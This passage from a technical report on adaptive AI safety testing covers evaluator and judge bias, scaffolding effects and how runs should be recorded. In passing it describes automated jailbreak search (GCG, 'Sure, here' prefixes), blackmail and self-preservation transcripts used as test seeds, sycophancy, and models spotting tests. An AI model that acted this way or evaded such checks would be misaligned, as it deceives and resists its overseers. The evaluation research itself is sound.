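| Model A fails | 100% | about 10% |
| Model B fails | about 10% | 100% |

Each model looks ten times worse on its own set. The useful comparison is between the two 10 percent figures, where each model faces items that the evaluator found with the other. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the number of items that each model fails in the whole pool, and let $o$ be the number that both fail. Then A fails $o/F_B$ of B's set, B fails $o/F_A$ of A's set, and

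$$\frac{\text{A's failure rate on B's set}}{\text{B's failure rate on A's set}} = \frac{o/F_B}{o/F_A} = \frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

The overlap cancels out in the ratio of the two failure rates. If A failed 200 items, B failed 100 and they had 60 in common, A would fail 60 percent of B's set and B would fail 30 percent of A's. The ratio is 2, which correctly shows that A fails twice as often.

This method is simple counting and isn't established for safety benchmarks. It works only if both searches draw on the same pool and find a representative sample of each model's failures. A search that keeps returning to a few topics won't find a representative sample, and newly written items may not come from a common pool. In those cases the crossed results can still reveal a bias, but the ratio won't reliably show which model is safer.

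Building the frozen set from a third model avoids targeting A or B directly. But if A is from the same family as the third model, it probably shares more of that model's weaknesses than B does, so the set will still be harder for A.

### Changing the evaluator

In Bloom's test for increasing cheerfulness, Gupta and colleagues used the same scenarios and the same judge, Claude Opus 4.1, for all four evaluator models. GPT-5's weak results as an evaluator therefore probably came from how it conducted the conversations. Opus 4.1, as an evaluator, was the best at separating the altered models from the ordinary ones. The team's informal impression is that GPT-5 is better at simulating technical environments such as coding tasks, so the best evaluator may depend on the behaviour being tested.

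If a weaker evaluator lowered every target's score by the same amount, the targets would still rank in the same order. Bloom's experiments on self-preference provide some evidence about whether rankings hold when the evaluation settings change. Kendall's W, the measure of agreement between the four Claude models' rankings, has the following formula for $n$ models ranked under $m$ settings:

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)},$$

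where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. If four settings all rank four models identically, the sums are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and $W = 1$. Random rankings give an average of $1/m$, which is 0.25 for four settings, so values have to be well above that to show real agreement.

| What the team varied | Settings | W | p-value | Average rank correlation between two settings |
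|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Maximum turns | 1, 2, 5 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of getting at least this much agreement from random rankings. The last column is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, where $m$ is the number of settings, five for the examples and four for each of the others. Gupta and colleagues call the rankings mostly robust to the number of examples and the length of the conversation, which seems a little generous for correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. For reasoning effort, the agreement was not clearly better than chance, and Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 changed places. Two reports that use the same evaluator model could therefore rank these models differently because of a single setting.

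Scores also depend on the target's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it could reason more, mainly because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own work. Comparisons should therefore include each target's reasoning effort.

### Changing the judge

Gupta and colleagues compared judge models' scores with human scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which helps when the elicitation rate counts only scores of 7 or more. However, the team had refined the judging instructions based on these two models' mistakes, so other judges might do better with instructions written for them.

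A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the right elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would rank them in the same order but count many more as showing the behaviour. The 40 transcripts in this comparison covered 12 behaviours, which is too few transcripts to check whether the judge is equally accurate for every target.

Unequal accuracy can make equally safe models look different. If a judge catches a share $T$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $F$ of safe responses, the expected reported failure rate is

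$$T\alpha + F(1 - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate. Suppose two models both fail 5 percent of the time and the judge catches 90 percent of the failures. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of one model's safe responses and 6 percent of the other's, the reported rates are 5.5 and 10.2 percent. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example of how this could happen. One model might produce confused text in response to an attack, which the judge mistakes for harmful content, while another gives a short refusal.

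Beyer and colleagues found signs of this problem when they scored about 5.3 million responses with two common safety judges. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by model and reached 24 percent, even though all four models compared were derived from Mistral 7B. At least one judge must therefore have been less accurate on some models than on others. Using the same judge for every target removes differences between judges, but that judge may still be more accurate on some targets than on others.

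Giving different judges the same written definition of safety may not make their verdicts agree either. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with safety policies that departed from the usual ones, for example by treating sexual content as safe. The judges mostly kept applying their own standard of what was unsafe. They did use new facts, such as an explanation of recent slang, so they weren't ignoring their instructions altogether. A benchmark that updates its safety policy but keeps its judge may therefore still apply something close to the old policy.

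### The same items in four configurations

Even identical items can give different results when the software around the model being tested, often called a scaffold, changes. A scaffold might give the model tools, prompt it to check its work or split a task into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models in four configurations on fixed questions about social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's stated opinion).

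In the direct configuration, the model simply answered the question. The ReAct configuration let it reason in steps and use three simple tools. In the critic configuration, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce configuration, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call and combined the answers.

| Configuration | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, non-sycophantic answers | Llama 4 Maverick, non-sycophantic answers |
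|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | 49.0% | 11.0% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 47.2% | 10.8% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 32.2% | 29.8% |

Opus led Llama by 38 points in the direct configuration but by less than 3 with map-reduce. Opus also fell from first to third among the five models with sycophancy results. The average over those five models rose by only 0.4 points because some models' gains offset other models' losses.

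Some of the overall drop in scores under map-reduce came from a change in the questions' form, so the lower scores don't simply mean that map-reduce made the models less safe. Most of these questions were multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the separate parts almost never included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, but Llama recovered nothing.

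The methods support the main result fairly well. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses and a margin of 2 percentage points within which two configurations would count as equivalent. ReAct and the critic fell within that margin overall. Gringras also lists the departures from the plan, including a different statistical model, an extra target model and a wrong output limit for the scaffolded runs.

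The sycophancy benchmark was added late, because the original questions turned out to test factual knowledge rather than sycophancy. Gringras also excluded 2,696 of 62,808 responses, including all 2,000 sycophancy responses collected for Gemini 3 Pro, because a different Gemini model had produced them. Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software, which could have biased the results in its favour. With Opus left out of the analysis, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 for the full group.

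A smaller, exploratory experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57 percent and Opus 42 percent in the multiple-choice version, but Opus scored 75 percent and GPT-5.2 60 percent in the open-ended one. A program scored one version and a model judged the other, so the scoring method may explain part of the change. Some of the experiment's numbers also differ from those in an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which gave a gap of 16.2 points between the two versions of the bias questions. The current paper gives 4.8.

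Smaller differences in setup also affect scores. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply, against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups. The attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent depending on details such as the prompt template and numerical precision, and fell to 47 percent without a system prompt.

These studies varied the conditions around a fixed set of questions or requests. In an adaptive benchmark, the same changes could also alter which questions come next. Two scores are therefore hard to interpret if one model ran with tools and a critic while the other answered directly, unless the aim is to compare the complete systems.

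### Making scores more comparable

Shared anchor items are a small fixed set that every target answers alongside its adaptive items. They allow a direct comparison, and they can also link two ability scales that come from different calibration groups. The mean-sigma method uses the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the anchors' difficulties on each scale:

$$A = \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}, \qquad B = \mu_{\text{old}} - A\mu_{\text{new}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{old}} = A\theta_{\text{new}} + B.$$

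Item difficulties convert the same way as abilities, and discriminations are divided by $A$. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −0.8, 0.4 and 1.6 on the old scale and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on the new one. Then $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1.0$, so an ability of 0.5 on the new scale is 1.6 on the old one. Since the average ability on the new scale is 0, the newer calibration group is one unit safer on average than the older group.

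The result depends heavily on the anchors. If developers trained the newer models on the hardest anchor and its new difficulty fell from 0.5 to −0.5, $A$ would become 2.08 and $B$ 2.13. The same model would then appear to have an ability of 3.17 instead of 1.6. An evaluator therefore needs many more than three anchors and should drop any whose change in difficulty doesn't fit the pattern of the others. Keeping the anchors secret reduces the risk of training on them, but makes it harder for others to check the result.

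Scores from different items can also be compared by using shared models instead of shared items, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does with its reference models, but this requires hundreds of extra responses per item.

Using equal budgets is simpler. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attack methods at either the same budget or the same success rate, and the same rule makes sense for comparing targets. The evaluator still has to choose a unit for the budget, because fifty attempts on a model that writes long answers may use several times as much compute as fifty on a model that gives short refusals. Reporting the success rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts, rather than only the final figure, takes little extra work and lets readers compare the results with tests that used a smaller budget.

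Keeping the evaluator model, the judge and their settings the same removes another source of differences. People also have to label some responses from each target to check whether the judge treats the targets equally. Beyer and colleagues suggest manually checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. At the false alarm rates in the earlier example, the judge would wrongly flag about one of 100 safe responses from one model and about six of 100 from the other. That would be a warning sign but not strong evidence of a difference.

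Human labels can also correct the score. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a method that takes the judge's average over all responses and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a smaller sample. For example, a judge might flag 10 percent of 1,000 responses. If the judge flagged 9 percent of a random 200 of those and people found failures in 5 percent of the same 200, the corrected rate is 10 + (5 − 9) = 6 percent. The evaluator has to do this separately for each target model, so the labelling grows with the number of models.

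The best check on frozen-set bias is to cross the item sets, so that every target also answers the items produced for the others. However, the number of responses grows quickly. With ten models and 50 items produced for each, crossing raises it from 500 to 5,000. In conversations, stored messages may not fit a new target's replies, so the evaluator can cross only the scenarios.

The simplest addition is a static companion test that gives every model the same prompts. Bloom's option for fixed single-turn prompts would work. If two models differ on both tests, the difference is less likely to come only from the adaptive items. If they differ only on the adaptive test, either one model has a weakness that appears only under follow-up questions or the evaluator suits one model better. Static tests often have leaked items and scores near the maximum, so finding no difference on one is weak evidence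 that the models are equally safe.

### Equal procedure or equal items

Fairness arguably requires the same procedure rather than the same items. Two job applicants can be interviewed fairly with different follow-up questions if the interviewer, time and standards are the same. Adaptive exams for people follow the same principle. The frozen-set example also supports this, because both models received the same items and one still had an unfair disadvantage.

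However, the same procedure may be better at finding one model's weaknesses than another's. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the target begin its answer with a set phrase, usually "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues point out that a model that normally uses different words to agree is harder to attack this way, so it looks safer than it is. An evaluator model could have a similar bias if its style of persuasion works on some targets but not others.

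Bloom's published benchmarks used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator for all 16 targets, several of which were Claude models. Opus might be better at finding weaknesses in other Claude models, or those models might be better at recognising its scenarios as tests. The published results can't rule out either possibility. The experiment with four evaluators used only altered and ordinary versions of Claude models as targets, so it doesn't show whether changing the evaluator would change the ranking of models from different developers.

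A crossed design could test this by running every target with at least two evaluator models from different developers. If one evaluator gets a behaviour from model A in 40 percent of conversations and from model B in 20 percent, while the other gets the reverse, neither result shows that one model is safer. If A scores worse with both evaluators by a similar amount, the ranking is much more convincing, although both evaluators could still miss the same problems.

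When the items come from a search for one model's failures, it is better to run the same procedure on both models than to give them the same items. Using the same items is better if someone chose them without reference to either model. A benchmark with one evaluator can support a claim such as "Claude Opus 4.1 elicited self-preservation from model A more often than from model B within five turns". To claim that A is generally more prone to self-preservation, a researcher would need similar results from other evaluators, and preferably from a static test.

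## What existing recording formats capture

Researchers can rejudge old responses or give one model's items to another only if someone has kept the items, responses and settings. For an adaptive test, it also helps to know why a target received a particular item, because the choice of items affects what the score means.

What a record must include to explain why each item was chosen depends on how the test picks its items. In the earlier example with three items, the rule always picks the most informative item left. A reader who has the item parameters, the prior and the scored answers can replay the test and see why item 3 followed a pass on item 1, so the record need not include the reason. ATLAS picks at random from five candidates, so a reader would also need the order of the items, and could learn only that each one was among the best five at the time. When an evaluator model writes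 the next message, there is no formula to replay, so the record has to include at least the model's instructions and the rest of its input up to that point.

Few formats store individual runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares its own format with fifteen earlier ways of documenting AI data, models and tests. Most of the fifteen describe a dataset, a model or a benchmark. Only Every Eval Ever and Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focus mainly on data from individual runs. Both are general-purpose formats rather than standards for adaptive safety tests.

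### A shared file for results

Every Eval Ever is a file format with a public repository of evaluation results. Two sources often report different scores for the same model and benchmark, and readers can't tell why. For example, the language model LLaMA 65B has MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different software. Batzner and colleagues designed the format to record both results with enough detail to explain the difference.

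Each record covers one run of one model and has five blocks. (IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts the last one separately, and so lists four.)

| Block | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, and whether the result comes directly from a run or from a paper or leaderboard |
| Model | The target's name and developer, and the hosted service or local software that ran it |
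| Configuration | Settings such as the temperature, the number of samples and the text that ends a response |
| Results | Each score with its range, its uncertainty and whether lower is better |
| Individual items (optional) | The prompts, responses, reference answers and scores, in a separate file |

The results block suits adaptive safety tests fairly well. It has a place for the standard error, which an ability estimate needs. It also records whether a higher or lower score is better, which is necessary because a safer model has a lower elicitation rate but a higher ability.

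The optional file has one row per item, with 17 fields. For an adaptive test, the most useful field is probably the item's hash, a code computed from the text of the prompt and the reference answer. Two targets that received the same question have the same hash for it, even if their records number the items differently. Batzner and colleagues matched items by hash and discovered that their HELM rerun had drawn different product listings. A reader with two ATLAS records for TruthfulQA could use the hashes to find the few questions that both models answered.

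None of the 17 fields gives an item's position in the run. An evaluator can put each item's position, difficulty and discrimination into a free-form field for extra data, and a reader could then replay the test. Without these values, a record of an adaptive run looks the same as a record of a random sample from the same item bank.

Records of conversations have a similar gap. The format classifies each item as single-turn, multi-turn or agentic, where agentic means that the target used tools. A conversation with five scripted user messages and one in which an evaluator model responded to the target five times would both count as multi-turn, so the record doesn't show whether or how the test adapted.

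### Identifying and correcting a run

Batzner and colleagues give each run a random identifier rather than one computed from its settings, because they didn't want to assume that a fixed list of settings uniquely identifies an evaluation. This is the right choice for adaptive tests, where two runs with identical settings can contain different items.

The drawback is that one run can enter the repository twice. The validation software warns about likely duplicates but accepts them. Each record also has a second, readable identifier that combines the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time. EvalEval's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments from a July 2026 review of version 0.2.2 by the research coalition that maintains the format. One commenter points out that the creation time, and therefore the identifier, changes when someone resubmits a record. A single adaptive run could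 then look like two runs that agreed perfectly, which would make the test seem more repeatable than it is. The optional item file would expose the duplicate, since two separate runs would rarely have identical responses throughout.

Contributors can't change a record once the repository has accepted it. To correct one, they add a new record, and the old one stays in place with a link to its replacement. If the source data turn out to be faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted but don't delete it. Batzner and colleagues present these rules as a proposal because they haven't yet been tested in a dispute.

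Keeping the old record is especially important for adaptive tests, because each score can affect which item comes next. Suppose the judge passes a target on item 1, so the procedure picks item 3, but a reviewer later decides that item 1 was a failure. If someone overwrote the original score, the record would show item 3 following a failure, even though the rule picks item 2 after a failure.

The links between records only connect a result to its correction, though. They don't show that an evaluator model developed one item from another.

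### Coverage and missing data

By 4 May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results from 31 evaluation frameworks and formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71 percent of the results came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. None of the 25 benchmarks with the most results is mainly a safety test, although both versions of RewardBench, which tests models that score other models' answers, include a safety score.

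The format accepts incomplete records, because otherwise it would exclude most existing results. If a setting is unknown, contributors are supposed to leave it out and mark it as missing instead of entering a default value. Many settings are missing. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, they found these average rates:

| Field | Share of records with a value |
|---|---|
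| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Hosted service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the response | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

If each result counts equally instead, the hosted service is missing or unknown for 98 percent of results. The figure is probably worse because many results come from papers, which seldom give such details. Fewer than a quarter of records include temperature, even though it has its own field and is one of the best-known settings. Evaluators would probably fill in free-form fields about item selection even less often, unless their software did it automatically.

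The format's own converter for results from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing framework, breaks the rule about default values. If an item has no numerical score, the converter gives it a score of 0 and marks it incorrect, so a missing judgment looks like a wrong answer.

In the three-item example, a target that passes item 1 has an estimated ability of 0.49. The estimate should stay at 0.49 if the judgment on item 3 is missing, but if a converter records the missing judgment as a failure, anyone who recomputes the estimate gets 0.30. A converter for adaptive safety tests that did the same would make targets look less safe whenever the judge crashed or refused to answer. The July review leaves open how the format should represent unknown values, including whether "unknown" should be the default for every kind of field.

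### No field for the evaluator model

The published field list for version 0.2.2 has no place for a model that writes items or plays the user. The model block describes only the target. The results block can store the judge and its prompt, but the judge may be a different model from the one that wrote the items. The `evaluator_relationship` field refers to the organisation that ran the test, not a model, and shows, for instance, whether that organisation also developed the target.

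The list also has no field for a parent item, an earlier item from which the evaluator model developed a new one. A researcher using a method such as Brown and colleagues' task elicitation could record every accepted question, but not which earlier failures it came from.

Branches are harder to represent because the format stores a conversation as a single list of messages, while a Petri auditor can return to an earlier point and continue differently. An evaluator could give each branch its own row with a shared item identifier. But without an additional field, a reader would have to compare the messages to find where the branches split, and couldn't be sure which branch came first.

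Evaluators can add all this information through free-form fields, but each team would choose its own names and structure, so software written for one team's records wouldn't work on another's. Evaluators can't add new fields at the top level of the file, which prevents the format from splitting into incompatible versions.

Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format works best for text-based evaluations of a single model and only partly supports evaluations with several agents. In the July review, a commenter asked how to submit results for systems that pass requests between models. The reply in EvalEval's summary was that a later, more modular version will support this. But the question was about systems under test, so the new version might still lack a field for the model that conducts the test.

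The rules for adding fields make early support less likely. At least one existing framework or published result must already report the information. Most contributors must consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they must expect other evaluators to be able to report it. These rules keep out fields that nobody would use, but a field for selection reasons must also wait until at least one adaptive tool reports them.

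### What readers see

Evaluation Cards combines run data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and information about models, so that readers can interpret the results. To decide what it should include, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

Each score has a path that shows what it measures. For GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the path lists the family of benchmarks, the organisation that combined them, the version with 500 problems, the advanced part of that version and the accuracy measure. This removes a lot of ambiguity for static tests. But the path has no level for the items a model received, so two ATLAS scores on TruthfulQA would have the same path even if the models answered different questions.

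The cards also show four signals about each result: how reproducible it is, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and how comparable it is with other results. The reproducibility signal depends mainly on the target model's sampling settings (temperature and top-p), the response limit, the prompt template and whether the model used reasoning. An evaluator could report all five for an adaptive run and still leave readers unable to recover its items.

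On its website for the cards, EvalEval asks developers for a somewhat longer list, including the testing software and its version, the test set and the number of attempts. Reporting the number of attempts would help readers compare budgets. For a test that draws from a bank, though, the test set's name would normally identify only the bank.

The comparability signal flags differences in setup and scores. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. The 5 percent threshold would produce many warnings for an adaptive test with a middling score, because two sets of 100 Bloom conversations can easily differ by that much by chance. A warning should prompt a closer look at the two runs, but the card may not contain the items a reader would need to compare them.

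Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so independent checks were rare. At least one basic reproducibility setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, outside organisations reported 16.6 percent of these settings and developers reported none.

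By design, the cards omit many decisions that evaluators make before and during a run, such as pilot tests and mid-run changes. These decisions are seldom published, and Reuel and colleagues worry that asking for them would discourage people from using the cards. They expect evaluators to document such decisions elsewhere, for example by preregistering a plan. This is sensible for a reporting tool, but the most important choices in an adaptive test happen during the run, and a card can explain them only if they were recorded elsewhere.

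### The recipe and the log

Bloom's seed configuration describes how to produce a test. Some settings apply to the whole run, and others apply only to writing the scenarios, conducting the conversations or judging them. Gupta and colleagues published the configurations for their benchmarks. The one for delusions includes a definition of the behaviour and two real examples of models encouraging health-related delusions or similar beliefs, and it sets the target's reasoning effort to none. The one for self-preservation uses a transcript of a model resorting to blackmail as its example, sets reasoning effort to low and includes no simulated user.

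A reader can learn from the configuration what the evaluator model was trying to elicit and under what limits, but not why it wrote, for example, its third message, because that message depended on the target's first two replies.

The configuration also doesn't show how it was revised. Gupta and colleagues describe a normal workflow in which researchers generate a few sample conversations, read them, and adjust the settings and prompts before starting the full run. This helps catch unrealistic scenarios. But if a researcher kept adjusting the settings until one target showed the behaviour, the published rate would partly reflect that search, much like results from a frozen set built from one model's failures, and readers couldn't tell from the final file.

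Inspect logs record what happened during a run. According to Batzner and colleagues, a log begins with the task, dataset, model, software versions and settings. It also lists, in order, the components that carried out the test, and includes the overall results, the timing and a trace of each sample (roughly one item or one rollout). Bloom can export its conversations in an Inspect-compatible format, so an evaluator could publish the recipe and the transcripts together.

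UK AISI's *inspect ai.log* lists four fields within each sample: messages, events, a store and attachments. The messages alone may not be enough to explain an evaluator model's choice, since the evaluator can have instructions or information that the target never saw. If the events include every call to the evaluator model with its full input, a reader could see what information the model had when it wrote each message. Some evaluator models also write out their reasoning first, although a model's stated reasoning isn't always the real reason for what it does.

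The store can hold other data under named keys. In release 0.3.284, for example, UK AISI enabled Inspect's viewer to play terminal recordings that a test had saved there under certain keys. An adaptive test could likewise save the ability estimate and the candidate items before each choice, to record the reasons for that choice. Inspect users would have to agree on key names before other software could read those reasons automatically.

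The person analysing a log may not see these fields, even when the log contains them. Inspect lets users leave out the messages, events, store and attachments when they load samples, presumably to make large logs easier to handle. It also stores repeated content as attachments, which a reader has to restore to see the full text. Someone who leaves these fields out may still have every score but no record of what happened during the run.

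Converting the log can also lose information. Batzner and colleagues' converter for Inspect carries over the messages, the tool calls, the list of components, the limits and, when available, the judge's prompt. They don't mention events or the store, so an evaluator who keeps only the converted file may lose selection reasons that were in the original log. The LM Evaluation Harness logs individual responses only if the user turned that option on before the run, and a converter can't recover responses that weren't logged.

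### The formats side by side

In this table, "recipe" means the instructions and settings for producing the items. "Present" means the format has a dedicated place for the information, and "possible" means an evaluator can add it in a free-form field. "Not established" means the published descriptions don't show whether the format can record the information.

| Format | Recipe | Items | Selection reasons | Branches | Judgments | Final score |
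|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever 0.2.2 | Possible | Present, in the optional file | Possible | Possible | Present, in the optional file | Present |
| Evaluation Cards | Possible, in the benchmark's description | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Present |
| Bloom's seed configuration | Present | Absent, unless the prompts are fixed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
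| Inspect log | Present | Present | Possible, in the store | Not established | Present | Present |

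## What a record of the generation process must contain

The four reproduction tasks described earlier, from recomputing a score to regenerating the whole test, require different parts of a record. To check whether the evaluator left out inconvenient results, a reader also needs an entry for every rollout that started, including those that were never scored.

None of the formats discussed so far requires all of this, so the record described here is a synthesis. Many of its entries already exist in Inspect, Petri or Every Eval Ever. Others, such as the parent of a newly written item, are inferred from what readers need to do. The record has three layers: a setup that describes the test before it begins, an event log of what happened at each step, and a summary of how the evaluator turned the events into a score.

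### The setup

The setup starts with the definition of the behaviour and any example transcripts, because adding one example raised the elicitation rate in Bloom's self-preference test. It also includes the exact versions and settings of the target, the evaluator model and the judge, and the full prompts for the evaluator and judge. Finally, it includes the budget, the stopping rule, and the code or instructions for the adaptation policy.

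If the test draws on an item bank, the setup includes the bank, each item's difficulty and discrimination, and the method used to estimate those values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, placed a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item intercept, which depends on discrimination and difficulty. Calibrating the same responses without these priors would give different item parameters, so an adaptive test would pick different items.

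The setup should list every setting, including any the evaluator left at its default. Meridian Labs, which hosts version 3 of Petri, says in its guide *Inspect Petri* that rollback is on by default and the realism filter, which screens the auditor's output, is off. If an evaluator turns the filter on without choosing a threshold, the minimum realism score is 0.6. A file with only the changed settings would omit these defaults, and a later version of the software could use different ones.

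Inspect lets an operator change some settings during a run, and UK AISI designed the log to keep each change with its time, author and reason. Inspect can also work out which settings applied at the end, but those aren't enough for an adaptive test. If someone lifted the time limit halfway through, the earlier rollouts had less time than the later ones, and the earlier results may have affected which items came next. The event log should therefore include each change at the point where it happened.

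A short history of the setup is also useful. It should list the earlier versions and the targets the evaluator tried them on, so readers can tell whether someone tuned the test until a particular model failed.

### The event log

Petri's *Transcripts*, the documentation for versions before 3.0, describes a log that records each added message, rollback and restart as an event and never deletes earlier events. The software uses the same events to build separate views of the conversation for the auditor, the target and the judge.

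An adaptive test needs the following entries for each step.

| Entry | What it holds | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| History | The earlier responses and scores that the adaptation policy received | See what the choice could have depended on |
| Item | The exact text and tools that the target received | Give the same item to another target |
| Parent | The earlier item, if any, that led to this one | Find items that may share an error |
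| Selection reason | The rule's inputs and result, where there is a rule | Replay the choice |
| Response | The target's full output, including any tool calls | Judge it again |
| Judgment | The score, the judge and any explanation | Recompute the final score |
| Updated state | The new ability estimate or the remaining budget | Find the step where a replay goes wrong |

The history entry should contain only what the policy received. GETA's generator receives less than the full log, while a Petri auditor's history includes abandoned branches.

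The item entry needs the exact input because software often changes an item before sending it to the model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)*, a position paper, presents OpenEval, a repository that stores the original item and the adapted input separately. A reader can then see whether a tool added an instruction or rearranged the answer options.

According to Anthropic, Petri's auditor can send messages, create simulated tools, make up their results, set the target's standing instructions, roll back or end the conversation, and write the beginning of the target's reply. The log of a conversation should mark each of these actions separately. If it merged the auditor's opening words with the rest of a reply, a second judge might blame the target for text that the auditor wrote.

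Inspect can already record much of this, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. The event for a model call records the model's role, input, settings and output, so a reader can tell the evaluator's calls from the target's. Other events record intermediate scores, changes to stored data and the type of limit that stopped a sample. Events can also form nested groups with parent identifiers, which a tool could use to mark branches. Inspect has no dedicated event for choosing the next item, but an evaluator could record the reason for the choice in a general information event.

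### The summary

The summary contains the scoring rule, the exclusions and the uncertainty. The scoring rule includes any threshold, such as Bloom's 7 out of 10, and how the evaluator treats missing judgments and abandoned branches.

The record must state how many items and models were excluded at each stage, and why. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after removing those that went unanswered or on which every model got the same result. Of their 192 models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks. Judge failures left 35 of these with at least one unscored item, so the analysis that found three underlying abilities used 134. Because the team reports these numbers, readers can see that judge failures removed about a fifth of the models with complete responses.

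Removing items on which all models get the same result makes sense for calibration, because those items don't help to tell models apart, but it would distort a failure rate. If a target fails 15 of 200 items, its failure rate is 7.5 percent. Removing 50 items that every model passes would raise the rate to 10 percent without any change in the target.

The uncertainty also depends on how the evaluator produced the items. Items with the same parent often resemble each other, so their results may be correlated. For families of $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each family, the effective number of independent items is approximately

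$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

Suppose an evaluator model writes 30 items from three parents, ten from each, and the correlation between items with the same parent is 0.5. The effective number of items is $30/5.5$, or about 5.5. A standard error calculated as if all 30 items were independent would be less than half the correct size. A reader needs the parent entries to correct it.

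### Entries that go missing

Rejected candidates are easy to lose because the evaluator doesn't use them in the final test. Suppose an evaluator model writes ten candidates for each of 100 places in a test, tries them all on the target and, for each place, keeps one that the target failed if there is one. If the target has an independent 5 percent chance of failing each candidate, the final test will have a failure rate of about 40 percent, although the target failed only about 50 of the 1,000 candidates. Both numbers are useful, but the first is misleading if the record omits the other 900 candidates.

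Retries can change a rate too. Repeating a request after a network fault is usually harmless, but if long conversations time out more often, replacing them with new attempts favours short ones. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a command that reruns only the failed samples of an interrupted test. The record should keep each failed attempt, its error and a link to its replacement.

A crash can also leave the log without samples that Inspect had completed but not yet written to disk. Inspect's recovery function can restore samples from a temporary database, then either leave the unfinished ones for a later retry or mark them as terminated by the operator. With the second option, the recovered log can have the status "success" even though some rollouts never finished. A reader therefore needs the number of rollouts that started as well as the final status.

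Refusals by the evaluator model are probably not random. If it refuses to write the most harmful scenarios, the test is milder, and the missing scenarios may be the ones the target would have handled worst. The judge can also refuse. According to Meridian Labs' release notes, Petri now keeps the transcript and stores an empty score with a refusal marker, whereas previously the refusal crashed the sample. If 20 of 100 conversations show the behaviour and the judge refuses to score five of those 20, dropping the five lowers the measured rate from 20 percent to about 16 percent (15 of 95).

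Petri's realism filter approves the auditor's output if the model behind the filter refuses or returns an invalid answer, so that the run can continue. An approval can therefore mean either that the model judged the output realistic or that it gave no valid answer. The log should record which of these happened.

Saving only the final conversation leaves out rollbacks. In an example from Petri's documentation, the target gives a date for the end of its training data, the auditor rolls back that reply, and the target then says it is unsure. The final view contains only the second answer, while another view contains both and marks where the conversation branched. By default, these versions of Petri also gave the judge the branch markers. A record should state which view the judge received, because seeing both answers might change the score.

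Cached responses can make a target look more consistent than it is. Software can store a model's response and reuse it when the same input appears again. If a tool uses one cached reply five times, the log will show five identical answers, but the target gave only one. Inspect records whether a call read from the cache. Meridian Labs changed Petri to keep separate cache entries for different branches, so two branches with the same input don't share a reply.

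Filtering rollouts after the judge scores them can also change the rate considerably. In this example, the evaluator starts 100 rollouts, the evaluator model refuses to finish ten, and the judge scores the other 90. The evaluator then removes 30 that look unrealistic, including three in which the target showed the behaviour.

| Rollouts counted | Number | Showing the behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
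| Those left after the filter | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| All those with a score | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| All those started, if the ten unfinished ones would have been safe | 100 | 18 | 18% |
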